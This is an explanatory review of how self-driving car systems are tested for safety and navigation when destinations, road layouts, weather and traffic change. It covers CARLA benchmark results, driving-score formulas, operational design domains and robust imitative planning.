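# How self-driving cars cope with changed destinations, road construction, weather and traffic: measuring safety and navigation

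## What counts as a changed environment, and how safety and navigation are scored

A self-driving car uses software to steer, accelerate and brake without a human driver. The software and its sensors (cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses) make up the driving system. Legal texts call it an automated driving system when it drives without human supervision. Engineers develop such a system on particular roads and in particular weather, using a limited number of recorded or simulated drives. The car may then have to reach an address it has never visited, get past a lane closed for construction, or drive in fog or in heavy traffic after a stadium event. Researchers, companies and regulators want to know whether it stays safe under these changes and whether it still reaches its destination.

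Navigation efficacy is how reliably a car reaches its destination in reasonable time and without getting stuck. Safety is a separate quantity, and much of the difficulty in interpreting this research comes from scores that combine the two.

### From destination to steering

Many driving systems work in stages. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the open-source driving simulator still used in much of the research, includes a compact example. A route planner searches the street network for a path from the car's position to its goal, then gives an instruction for each junction to turn left, turn right or go straight on. Perception software labels every pixel of the camera image as road, sidewalk, lane marking, moving object or static object. A second planner, which is a set of hand-written rules, picks one of five modes, such as following the road or stopping for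 a hazard, and sets a series of target positions a short way ahead. A controller converts those positions into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues gave their cars no detailed map, but many other systems rely on a high-definition map, a stored record of lanes, signs and signals. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* sets the rules for the CARLA Leaderboard, the simulator's public competition, where entrants may load such a map on the MAP track but not on the SENSORS track. On both tracks, the car receives the route as a list of points, sometimes hundreds of metres apart, each with a command such as a left turn or a lane change, and must find a drivable path between them.

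The alternative is an end-to-end design, in which one trained network replaces both perception and the planner. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested a version that used a camera image, the car's speed and the current route command to produce steering, throttle and brake commands directly. It was trained on about 14 hours of human driving. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that current networks often keep internal representations of lanes, objects and free space, and that most output a path for a separate controller to follow. Both kinds of network keep the route command, because the same view of a junction can call for a left turn on one trip and a right turn on the next.

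### Four kinds of change

When the destination or route changes, the roads stay the same but the car must combine them differently. This tests the route planner, the coverage of the map, and whether the system follows its route commands or just repeats the turns most common in its training. Researchers do not always count this as a change. In the 2017 CARLA tests, even the "training" condition used start and goal points that were new to the cars.

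Road layout changes include an unfamiliar town, a roundabout, or a work zone (a stretch of road altered by construction or maintenance). With these changes, the stored map may show lanes that no longer exist, the perception system may have to interpret cones instead of painted markings, and the planner may need a manoeuvre it almost never performs, such as crossing into the opposite lane. If the road is closed, the route has to change too.

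Weather affects the sensors and perception first, and then the controller, because a car needs more distance to brake on a wet road. In a system built in stages, perception errors carry over into later stages. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that when perception could not reliably find a drivable path, the rule-based planner could not navigate to the destination consistently, so the system either worked well or failed completely.

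Traffic mostly makes planning harder, because the planner has to predict what other road users will do and find a gap. It can also make perception harder when road users look unfamiliar. A deer crossing the street requires the same braking as a pedestrian, but a network that has learned to brake for pedestrian shapes may not brake for the deer.

### Handling a change, or keeping away from it

Two easily confused terms describe the limits of a driving system. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) treats it as the setting in which learned systems become unreliable, often while their confidence stays high. Designers declare a system's operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023),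 following the engineering standard SAE J3016, defines it as the operating conditions for which a system or feature was specifically designed, including limits of place, weather and time of day.

Standardland's *ODD* gives two examples of the conditions a system can be designed for. The first limits a system to slow traffic on access-controlled freeways, in fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction, so a designer can exclude work zones. The second limits a vehicle to a defined area, daylight and speeds of no more than 25 miles per hour.

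The domain a company declares for its cars can differ from the conditions its training data cover. A company may declare that its cars handle lane closures, and the cars may then meet an arrangement of barriers unlike any in their training. This is a distribution shift even though it falls inside the domain. The reverse also happens, when a company bars its cars from freeways that its training data cover in depth.

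A developer therefore has two ways to deal with a change, and both need proof. Under the guidance in University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, developers should show that the vehicle operates safely within its defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a minimum-risk condition. If they cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough, they may have to narrow the defined conditions further. Detection is important because some changes come without warning. An operator can keep a fleet off the road when snow is forecast, but the car itself has to detect a lane that a crew closed twenty minutes ago.

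Regulators have started to require these declarations. In June 2026 a United Nations vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft rules required manufacturers to describe the domain by geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting, and other road users and traffic, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). That list covers all four kinds of change above.

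Exclusion makes the service worse for passengers, because a car that may not use the freeway takes longer and one that stops at every cone may never arrive. It also limits what anyone can learn from a fleet's record, since cars that stay parked in snow produce no evidence about driving in snow.

### Arrival and infractions

The success rate is the share of test drives that reach the destination under the rules of the test, which vary widely. Dosovitskiy and colleagues counted a drive as successful if the car reached its goal within the time it would take to drive the best path at 10 km/h. They logged collisions and driving on the sidewalk, but these did not end the drive or make it a failure. Filos and colleagues counted only drives that reached the destination without a collision or a breach of a traffic rule. A car that collided on every drive could therefore score 80% under the first rule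 but would score 0% under the second.

Route completion is the percentage of the route's length that the car covers. It is informative on long routes, but nearly every car finishes short ones. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a benchmark whose routes average 219 metres, therefore omits it.

Infractions per kilometre is the number of infractions divided by the distance driven. Some papers report the inverse, the average distance between infractions, so that a higher number is better. The definition of an infraction depends on the test. For example, the cars in the 2017 study were allowed to ignore traffic lights and speed limits. The measure can also favour a car that barely moves, because it has little chance to commit an infraction.

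### The driving score

The CARLA Leaderboard combines progress and infractions in a single number. For each route,

driving score = R × P

where R is route completion, from 0 to 100, and P is an infraction penalty that starts at 1 and falls towards 0. The final score is the average over all routes. The formula for P depends on the version. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplies P by a fixed factor, so that two collisions with vehicles leave 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* has the same multiplied factors for a shorter list of infractions. Version 2.1, the current one, uses

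P = 1 / (1 + Σ c × n)

where n is the number of infractions of each type and c is the coefficient for that type.

| Infraction | Factor in 2.0 | Coefficient c in 2.1 | P after one infraction in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
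| Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Taking over four minutes to clear a blocked scenario | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Driving much slower than nearby traffic (largest penalty) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

CARLA versions 2.0 and 2.1 give nearly the same score for a single infraction, but their scores differ more as infractions accumulate. When CARLA moved to version 2.1 in March 2025, the organisers explained that they had changed the scoring because entrants had learned to gain points by stopping early on purpose. If a car on a 10-kilometre route hits another vehicle once in every kilometre, under version 2.0 it has 6 points after one kilometre, 7.2 after two, 6.5 after three, and 0.6 if it finishes, so it scores highest by stopping after two kilometres. Under version 2.1 it has 8.3 points after two kilometres and 12.5 at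 the end. The organisers advise against comparing scores across the two versions.

Bench2Drive, a widely used set of 220 short CARLA routes, still uses an older formula that multiplies penalties, according to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The paper also shows that scoring details can change a result substantially. One system, Hydra-NeXt, scores 65.89 when slow driving lowers the driving score and 73.86 when the benchmark reports slowness separately and allows more time.

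The Leaderboard applies the same penalty for waiting too long at an obstruction as for running a red light. It also ends a run when the car strays more than 30 metres from its assigned route, so a car that sensibly avoided a closed street by taking the next one would usually lose credit for the rest of the route.

### A worked example

Suppose two cars drive the same route. One hits a pedestrian but finishes the route. The other stops safely halfway when it meets something it cannot handle, and stays there until the simulator ends the run.

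- The car that hit a pedestrian scores 100 × 0.5 = 50.
- The car that stopped scores 50 × 1 = 50.

The result is the same under versions 2.0 and 2.1, though regulators and passengers would not treat these two drives as equal. The success rate is also a poor way to compare them, because both drives fail under the strict rule, while under the 2017 rule the car that hit a pedestrian succeeds and the car that stopped fails. The difference is clear only when route completion and infractions are reported separately. The first car completed the route but hit a pedestrian, and the second completed half the route with no infractions. Developers would also respond to the drives differently, because the first car needs to detect or yield to people, while the second needs a way to get moving again, perhaps through remote assistance, in which a person at a distance advises the car without steering it.

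Benchmark driving scores do not reliably rank a car that stops for an obstruction above one that hits it. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) tested driving systems in simulation on a road with a car parked on each side, moving the parked cars closer together in steps to give twelve corridor widths. The four narrowest were too tight to pass with a safe margin, so the right decision was to stop. Each system was run three times per width. SimLingo, which is built on a vision-language model, hit the obstruction in all twelve of its runs at these four widths and averaged a driving score of 52.2. The three systems that stopped every time averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. Another system, BridgeDrive, also hit the obstruction in all twelve runs but averaged only 36.1.

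Bulat and colleagues propose a different summary, decision accuracy, which averages the share of passable scenarios that the car gets through cleanly and the share of impassable ones in which it stops. A car that always stops scores 0.5, and a car that always drives on scores 0.5 at most. Across their scenario families that include a reason to stop, a rule-based expert with access to the simulator's internal data scored 0.74, and the best learned system scored 0.60. The measure requires knowing in advance which gaps are passable, which a simulator can provide but someone would have to measure on a city street.

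### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

All the scores so far come from closed-loop tests, in which the system's actions change what it encounters next. If it drifts left, the next camera image shows the road from further left, and it must recover. In an open-loop test, the system receives a recording of a real drive and proposes a path but does not drive it. A program then compares that path with the one the human driver took.

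The usual open-loop measure is displacement error. If s(t) is the proposed position at time step t, s*(t) the recorded one, and T the number of steps, then

average displacement error = (1/T) × Σ ‖s(t) − s*(t)‖

final displacement error = ‖s(T) − s*(T)‖

Both measures are distances, normally in metres. Open-loop tests are fast, cheap and repeatable, and they use real sensor data, but each recording contains only one driver's choice on one day. Guan and colleagues note that open-loop scoring penalises safe alternatives to that choice, and that it tests the system only in positions a human driver reached, not in the awkward ones the system's own small errors would lead to. Relying on one driver's choice is a bigger problem in a changed environment, where there may be several reasonable ways past a row of cones.

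Wang and colleagues collected published scores for systems that had taken both open-loop and closed-loop tests, to check whether open-loop results predict closed-loop ones. For seven systems, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and driving score, where a perfect predictor would give −1. The seven pairs of values they print give a correlation closer to −0.14, and with so few systems neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. UniAD had the smallest displacement error of the seven and the second-worst driving score.

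A newer open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM, agrees much better with closed-loop results. It lays a four-second proposed path over a real recording and checks for collisions, leaving the drivable area and progress along the route, among other things, although the recorded traffic does not react. Across eight systems, a small sample, its overall score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score. SafeDrive had the best collision and lane-keeping scores of the eight and came third in NAVSIM, but it came fifth in the closed-loop test, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for slow driving. Progress alone predicted the driving score better (0.83) than collision avoidance did (0.45), partly because the collision scores all lay between 97.8 and 99.5, leaving little difference to rank the systems by. Even so, the comparison is a reason for caution in treating the driving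 score as a measure of safety.

### The generalization gap

A score under changed conditions means little without the score under familiar ones. The generalization gap is the fall between them. *BLUE* (2026), a paper on driving with language models, writes out the formula that the Fail2Drive benchmark uses:

relative change = 100 × (changed score − familiar score) / familiar score

Gerstenecker and colleagues compute it on pairs of routes with the same place and traffic that differ only in the factor being tested. Without this pairing, a lower score in a new town might be due to harder junctions as much as unfamiliar ones.

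The size of the gap depends on which score is used. In the reported results, SimLingo's success rate fell from 79.3% to 55.0%, a relative drop of 30.6%, while its driving score fell by only 13.2%. A small gap can also make a weak system look good. TCP, an older camera-based network, lost 0.8% of its driving score, but it started with only 24.7 points.

No single test shows everything that matters when the road changes. Guan and colleagues argue that each claim needs a form of testing that can support it, and this also applies outside the laboratory.

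| Kind of evidence | Loop | What it can observe | What it cannot observe alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator experiments | Closed | Arrival, infractions and recovery when one condition changes | Whether real sensors, roads and people would give the same result |
| Altered recordings of real traffic | Open, or closed if software simulates the response | How a proposed path responds to a new goal or obstacle | Natural reactions of other drivers to the car's new behaviour |
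| Datasets of work zones and outdated maps | Open | Whether perception finds cones, closed lanes and map errors | Whether the car would get through safely |
| Trials with real vehicles | Closed | Arrival, hesitation and human takeovers on actual roads | Rates of rare crashes |
| Incident reports and recalls | Closed | Particular failures in service, including ones nobody had tested for | How often they happen per kilometre |
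| Fleet statistics | Closed | Crash rates within the operational design domain | Performance in conditions the fleet avoids |

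## Simulator tests in new towns, new weather and heavier traffic

The standard simulator test of changed surroundings is to train a driving system in one town and a few kinds of weather, then test it in a town and weather left out of training. This design comes from the 2017 CARLA experiment, in which Dosovitskiy and colleagues used Town 1, with 2.9 km of road, for training and kept Town 2, with 1.4 km, for testing. The training weathers were clear day, clear sunset, daytime rain and daytime after rain. The new weathers were a cloudy day and soft rain at sunset.

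Each car had four tasks: reach a goal straight ahead, reach a goal one turn away, find a goal anywhere in town, and repeat the third task among other cars and pedestrians. Routes for the last two tasks averaged 770 metres in Town 1 and 360 metres in Town 2. Every combination of task, town and weather set had 25 drives. A drive counted as a success if the car arrived in time, even if it had collided with something, run a red light or broken the speed limit.

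The test compared three systems: the staged system with its hand-written rules, the network that imitated human drivers, and a network trained by reinforcement. The reinforcement network learned by trial and error over the equivalent of 12 days of driving, with rewards for progress and penalties for collisions. The table gives the systems' success rates in per cent, in the order staged / imitation / reinforcement.

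| Task | Familiar town and weather | New weather | New town | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 98 / 95 / 89 | 100 / 98 / 86 | 92 / 97 / 74 | 50 / 80 / 68 |
| One turn | 82 / 89 / 34 | 95 / 90 / 16 | 61 / 59 / 12 | 50 / 48 / 20 |
| Anywhere in town | 80 / 86 / 14 | 94 / 84 / 2 | 24 / 40 / 3 | 47 / 44 / 6 |
| Anywhere, with traffic | 77 / 83 / 7 | 89 / 82 / 2 | 24 / 38 / 2 | 44 / 42 / 4 |

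On the hardest task, the imitation network's success rate fell by one percentage point in new weather and by 45 points in the new town, even though the routes in the new town were less than half as long. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that new weather is easier to handle than a new town, and they suggest this is because the network trained in four weathers but only one town. They also note that the second town had different textures and 3D models. A network could therefore fail there because of the new street layout or the new visual appearance, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

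### Were the held-out weathers severe enough?

The new weather was probably no harder than the training weather. *Learning by Cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) reused the same weather conditions and lists the training rain as heavy and the held-out rain as soft, so the "new" rain was milder than the rain the networks had trained on. The simulator then offered only midday and sunset light, and neither set included night, thick fog or snow.

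The scores also suggest that the held-out weathers were not much of a challenge. In Town 2, switching from the training weathers to the held-out ones raised the staged system's success on the hardest task from 24% to 44%, and the imitation network's from 38% to 42%. Dosovitskiy and colleagues say the staged system's perception happened to work better in the test weathers. The one large exception was on straight roads in Town 2, where the same change in weather cut the staged system's success from 92% to 50%.

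The success rate also did not capture some of the danger. In the familiar town, the imitation network hit another car once every 3.26 km in the training weathers and once every 1.86 km in the new ones, while its success rate barely changed. Its collisions with pedestrians became rarer, so the results are mixed, but they do not support the claim that the change of weather had no effect on safety.

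The experiment supports only the claim that a network trained in several kinds of weather can cope with another kind that resembles them. It gives no reason to think that weather in general matters less than place.

### Traffic density as a controlled factor

The 2017 tasks had either no traffic or some traffic, and collisions did not count. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) changed both in its NoCrash benchmark. It kept CARLA's two towns and a split of four training weathers and two held-out ones. Each car drove between the same 25 pairs of start and goal points in an empty town, in regular traffic with a moderate number of cars and pedestrians, and in dense traffic. Any collision above a set force ended the drive as a failure, but running a red light did not.

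The researchers' own network, CILRS, used camera images, speed and route commands to imitate a simulated expert driver. They compared it with CIL, an earlier imitation network; CAL, which predicts quantities such as the state of the next traffic light and passes them to a rule-based controller; and MT, which also learns to label the parts of the scene. The table gives each system's success rate first in the familiar town and weather, then in the new town and new weather.

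| System | Empty | Regular | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIL | 79 → 24 | 60 → 13 | 21 → 2 |
| CAL | 81 → 25 | 73 → 14 | 42 → 10 |
| MT | 84 → 57 | 54 → 32 | 13 → 14 |
| CILRS | 97 → 90 | 83 → 56 | 42 → 24 |

CILRS's score fell by 55 points between empty streets and dense traffic in familiar surroundings, and by 66 in new ones. Changing the town and weather in empty streets lowered it by only 7. Codevilla and colleagues conclude that learned drivers have much more trouble with large numbers of cars and pedestrians than with a new environment. That holds for CILRS, but new surroundings lowered CIL's score by 55 points in empty streets, about as much as dense traffic did.

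Even the 7-point figure depends on the weather. When Chen and colleagues reran CILRS on a later version of CARLA, it completed 87% of the empty-street drives in the town it had trained in, under the weathers it had trained on. Under those same weathers it completed only 51% in the new town, a drop of 36 points. Under the held-out weathers, it completed 90% in the new town. The held-out weathers were easier, which had hidden most of the drop from changing towns.

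Codevilla and colleagues also found that some cars stopped and never set off again. In the training recordings, a stationary car usually stays stationary for the next moment, so the network learned to associate standing still with not accelerating. More data made this worse, and in most conditions networks trained on 10 hours of driving did better than networks trained on 100. The researchers also trained CILRS repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of its examples. In dense traffic, one network failed mostly by hitting other vehicles. Another, with identical settings, crashed less but ran out of time more often because it kept stopping where there was no threat. Over twelve such trainings, they reported 42% variation in dense-traffic success. A small difference between two systems in dense traffic may therefore be due to chance in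 training.

### Near-perfect scores in the second town

By the end of 2019, scores on the original test were near the maximum. Chen and colleagues trained a "privileged" driver that could see a perfect overhead map of lanes, traffic lights and road users, then used it to teach a second driver that had only a camera. Because the teacher could show what to do from any position and for any route command, the student could also learn how to respond after its own mistakes. On the third task in the new town and weather, success rose from 20% with direct imitation of the simulator's expert to 100% with the full two-stage method. The student scored 100% on all four of the 2017 tasks in Town 2 under the held-out weathers, and on NoCrash it scored 100%, 94% and 85% in empty, regular and dense traffic.

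These results came from version 0.9.5 of CARLA, which had no working controller for pedestrians. Chen and colleagues tested CILRS on the 2017 traffic task and found the task no easier in this version. On NoCrash, however, CILRS completed 67% of dense-traffic drives in the new town and weather in their rerun, against 24% in Codevilla's original test. Version 0.9.6 introduced new graphics and pedestrian behaviour, and Chen and colleagues retrained their drivers on it. The next table gives the percentage of successful drives in the second town.

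| Traffic | Student, version 0.9.5, new weather | Student, version 0.9.6, familiar weather | Student, version 0.9.6, new weather | Teacher, version 0.9.6, new weather | CARLA's autopilot, version 0.9.6, new weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 100 | 100 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Regular | 94 | 94 | 62 | 93 | 99 |
| Dense | 85 | 51 | 39 | 45 | 59 |

In empty streets the teacher, which does not depend on the camera, still finished every drive, so the student's 30-point loss in new weather must come from the camera images. Under the older graphics, weather settings with the same names had not lowered the student's score. In dense traffic, the teacher finished only 45% of drives even with perfect information, and the simulator's own autopilot finished only 59%. Most of the student's failures in dense traffic therefore had little to do with vision, and some of those drives may have been nearly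 impossible for any driver.

The same retrained student also scored 100% on the 2017 tasks in the new town and new weather. In NoCrash, a drive fails if the car collides with anything, and a sunset after rain replaces a cloudy noon after rain as one of the two held-out weathers. One or both of those changes lowered the student's score from 100% to 70% on empty streets in a single town. Guan and colleagues argue that progress in driving networks is hard to interpret without consistent benchmarks, and these scores illustrate the problem.

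A simpler objection to the near-perfect scores is that they come from a single unfamiliar town with 1.4 km of road. The CARLA Challenge, an open competition that began in 2019, tested cars on maps they had not seen, with lane changes and with traffic lights in both American and European positions. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, who won its camera-only track, called it much harder than the 2017 benchmark in *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (2019).

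### Towns and traffic in current tests

The most widely used CARLA benchmark no longer separates the towns and weather used for training from those used for testing. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the official training set of this benchmark, Bench2Drive, as 10,000 short clips from 12 towns and 23 kinds of weather. Training on the full set leaves few unfamiliar places in the simulator for testing. Gerstenecker and colleagues object that benchmarks typically reuse training scenarios in their tests, so a high score can reflect memorization. Their Fail2Drive is one response to this problem, and CARNOVEL, a set of unfamiliar road shapes, was an earlier one.

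Researchers still use NoCrash, but often only part of it. *PlanRL* (2026) tests planners in dense traffic on 25 routes in each of the two original towns, with the weather fixed at a clear sunset. Fixing the weather is reasonable for planners that receive the true state of the scene, because rain would not affect their input, but the results don't measure how well planners cope with different weather.

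Some recent papers still train in one town and test in others, with very different results. *CORAL* (2026) trained a lidar-based driving system in Town05 and ran 100 drives in each of seven towns it had never seen. The system succeeded in 94% of drives in Town03, 83% in Town02, 78% in Town07 and 68% in Town04, the lowest of the seven. The routes were only 100 to 150 metres long and had no other traffic, so a failed drive usually meant the car had hit a stationary object. Lidar may also have helped, since it measures shapes and is unaffected by the colours and textures that changed between towns in the 2017 tests.

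*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports less encouraging results. VLM-RL, one of the methods it compares, finished 40% of its drives in Town 2, where it had trained, 3% in Town 1 and none in Town 5. The paper also tests the methods with 0, 20 or 40 other vehicles on the road, after training with 20. With 40 vehicles, the best method finished 33% of its drives and the others between 20% and 27%. These systems learn largely by trial and error, an approach that also did badly in 2017. Larger networks trained on many towns would probably do better, but the near-perfect scores of 2019 don't show that the field has solved driving in new towns and heavy traffic.

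### Fog, storms and darkness

*WZPlanner* (Sahu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is the cleanest recent test of weather because it replays the same scenes and changes only the weather and time of day. The team built 76 work-zone scenarios in six CARLA towns and ran each one on a clear day, in fog at dusk and in a storm at night. They compared two versions of their own system, BF++, with SimLingo, which drives from a camera, and TransFuser++, which combines a camera with lidar. The driving scores below cover the 211 routes that all four systems had completed when the comparison was made.

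| System | Clear day | Foggy dusk | Stormy night | Change, clear to storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF++, camera and lidar | 68.0 | 63.7 | 61.6 | −6.4 |
| BF++, camera | 65.8 | 64.1 | 59.0 | −6.8 |
| SimLingo | 60.1 | 59.8 | 57.9 | −2.2 |
| TransFuser++ | 25.2 | 26.5 | 26.4 | +1.2 |

The losses are small even though these conditions are much harsher than a cloudy day and soft rain, but there are reasons to interpret them cautiously. BF++ was trained on data that included dusk, night and heavy rain, so a storm at night was not new to it. Both versions of BF++ also leave braking to a separate lidar with fixed rules, so the car can still detect an obstacle when the camera image is foggy. TransFuser++ did so badly on a clear day that its score had little room to fall. SimLingo's result is the most interesting of the four because it lost only 2.2 points with neither lidar nor that braking rule.

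Place mattered more than weather here, as it had in 2017. BF++ had trained in Town01 and Town10. When Sahu and colleagues tested it on recorded scenes from four other towns, the average error of its chosen path rose from about 0.08 metres to 0.6 metres. In the closed-loop drives, 77% of collisions happened in two of the unfamiliar towns, Town02 and Town05, which together had 24 of the 76 scenarios. In both 2017 and these tests, the systems had seen many kinds of weather but few towns.

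Driving performance drops sharply in conditions chosen to defeat a camera. *Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models* (2026) tested the CILRS network from NoCrash in dense fog and night-time glare in CARLA. The network succeeded in 52.4% of drives with the ordinary camera image. When simulated heat-camera data was added to the image, the same unchanged network succeeded in 86.5%, and the collision figure fell from 32.0 to 3.5. The heat data came from the simulator's own labels of what each pixel shows, which are far better information than a real heat camera would provide. The 34-point gain is therefore much better read as a measure of how far the fog and glare reduced the success rate than as a forecast of what a heat camera would recover on a real road.

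Simulators that rebuild real streets from sensor recordings could make such tests more realistic, but weather is hard to reproduce in them. *AETHER* (2026), one such testbed, simulates other road users who react to the car but does not yet model weather or traffic lights. *GSRAIN* (2026) adds rain of graded intensity to reconstructed streets and lets a driving system drive through them. The system braked and accelerated later in rain than in clear weather. Its riskiest plans and its least comfortable driving came at different rain intensities, so a test in only the heaviest rain could miss the worst case. None of these tests includes a flooded road, a hazard that driverless fleets have met in service.

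### From worse detection to worse driving

Far more papers measure how bad weather affects object detection than how it affects driving, but a steady detection score is poor evidence that a car will drive normally. *GSRAIN* tested several object detectors on images of two rainy junctions, and one detector's score stayed near 0.85 at every rain intensity. Rain did delay the reactions of the driving system, but that was separate software tested on different scenes, so the two results do not contradict each other.

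The usual measure of a detector, average precision, summarizes its performance over every possible confidence threshold, but a car has to act on one. As *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, the measure therefore does not show how many objects the car would miss at that threshold. Averaging over object types also hides large differences between them. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) found that performance on pedestrians typically fell by less than 15% in fog and snow, while losses for trucks in snow and at night exceeded 80% in several cases.

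Another problem with comparing recordings made in different weather is that the scenes also differ. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) studied lidar detection in winter recordings and found that it could improve as the snowfall got heavier, and that the complexity of the objects in the scene mattered more than the snow. This is a strong argument for replaying the same scene in different weather, which is easy in a simulator and close to impossible on a road.

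The distance at which a car detects something is more useful for judging how it will drive. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found that fog density and the height of the sun affected detection more than other weather settings, and that confidence fell steadily as the fog thickened. In one simulation, with clear weather but a partly hidden stop sign, the detectors became confident only within 13.55 metres of the sign. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers that distance in about one second. Even if it reacts instantly, it needs about 13 metres to stop when braking hard on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared. On a wet road that allows only 5 metres per second squared, it needs about 18 metres and runs past the sign. When detection is already late, rain can therefore cause a car to run a stop sign even if it does not delay detection further.

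Some driving networks plan to go faster in fog, when a careful human driver would slow down. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) added fog, rain and glare to recorded camera images and gave them to driving models built on vision-language models. In 42 scenes, the planned path led to a collision only when fog was added. In 90.5% of those scenes, the plan made in fog covered more distance in five seconds than the plan made in clear weather. On average it went 4.77 metres further, or nearly one metre per second faster. Rain had a similar effect in 30 scenes. These are open-loop results, so a real car might have braked a moment later when the obstacle came into view, but it would have been going faster when it did.

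Other open-loop studies disagree about which weather is worst. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) tested a driving model that adjusts itself to poor images as it runs. Its planned paths collided in 0.14% of cases with clean images, 0.15% in the heaviest fog and 0.14% in the heaviest snow. Only severe darkness made a clear difference, at 0.32%. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) compared fog, snow and changes in brightness across six models and found that snow did the most damage. Each study adds its own artificial snow to the images and tests different models, so "heavy snow" may not mean the same thing in both. The second study also tried adapting the models while they ran to reduce the errors. In the heaviest fog, this removed 57.6% of the added displacement error but only 23.3% of the added collisions.

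## Tests on unfamiliar road shapes, and whether the system detects the unfamiliarity

A new town can have the same kinds of junction as the town where a car trained. In 2020 Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, a set of CARLA tests on roads with unfamiliar shapes. Their cars learned to drive in Town 1, where they met no roundabouts, hills or odd-angled turns, and then had to reach set destinations on roads with these features. The benchmark has five start-destination pairs on roundabouts, four on hills, seven on odd-angled turns and eleven in a busy town, with ten trials of each pair.

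Every system imitated CARLA's autopilot. The tests included CIL, the student and teacher networks of Chen and colleagues, and DIM, an earlier planner that searches for the path a single network scores as most typical of an expert driver. The last three rows of the table show versions of the researchers' method, robust imitative planning, which uses several such networks. Success rates follow the strict rule (arrival without an infraction) and are given as percentages with the reported error margins. All figures are rounded.

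| System | Odd-angled turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIL | 66 ± 7 | 60 ± 29 | 20 ± 0 | 5 ± 6 |
| Student (camera) | 0 ± 0 | 50 ± 0 | 8 ± 11 | 20 ± 13 |
| Teacher (perfect information) | 3 ± 6 | 5 ± 11 | 0 ± 0 | 65 ± 8 |
| DIM | 74 ± 11 | 70 ± 11 | 20 ± 9 | 47 ± 15 |
| Robust planning, most optimistic network | 69 ± 9 | 75 ± 0 | 6 ± 10 | 51 ± 21 |
| Robust planning, average of networks | 84 ± 14 | 98 ± 8 | 38 ± 6 | 65 ± 23 |
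| Robust planning, most pessimistic network | 87 ± 14 | 88 ± 13 | 42 ± 6 | 63 ± 5 |

Filos and colleagues write that the student and DIM both scored close to 100% on the older test in Town 2 but almost 0% on roundabouts. Their table gives higher roundabout scores, 8% and 20%. The best version of the new method reached only 42%.

The teacher had perfect information and managed 65% in the busy town, but it completed none of its roundabout drives, so poor vision cannot explain the failure. The 2017 tests could not separate the effect of a new street layout from that of a new visual appearance, and this result points to layout. Layout does not explain everything, however, because the student beat the teacher on hills by 50% to 5%.

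### Choosing a path that no network rejects

Robust imitative planning guards against confident mistakes by training several networks and comparing their opinions of each path.

1. Engineers train K networks on the same demonstrations, each with different random starting values and its own random resample of the data. Given a scene x, network k rates how likely an expert would be to drive a path y:

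   log q_k(y | x) = Σ_t log N(s_t ; μ_k(t), C_k(t))

Here s_t is the car's position at step t, and N is a normal distribution. The network predicts the distribution's mean μ and covariance C from the scene and the car's earlier positions.

2. The variance of these ratings across the K networks measures their disagreement:

   u(y) = Var_k [ log q_k(y | x) ]

   In familiar scenes the networks should agree, so a high variance signals unfamiliarity.

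3. The planner picks the path whose worst rating is best:

   y* = argmax_y min_k [ log q_k(y | x) + log p(G | y) ]

The last term is larger when the path ends closer to the goal G. The milder version of the method uses the average instead of the minimum, and the optimistic version uses the maximum.

Suppose a car with three networks reaches its first roundabout, and three candidate paths end equally close to the goal. The ratings below are invented. A rating closer to zero means the path is more like one an expert would drive.

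| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Worst | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the central island | −1 | −2 | −8 | −3.7 | −8 | 9.6 |
| Round the island the wrong way | −9 | −1 | −8 | −6.0 | −9 | 12.7 |
| Round the island the right way | −4 | −5 | −3 | −4.0 | −5 | 0.7 |

Network 1 alone would drive over the island, and network 2 alone would go round it the wrong way. Averaging their ratings also chooses the path over the island, because two good ratings outweigh one very bad one. The pessimistic rule chooses the correct path.

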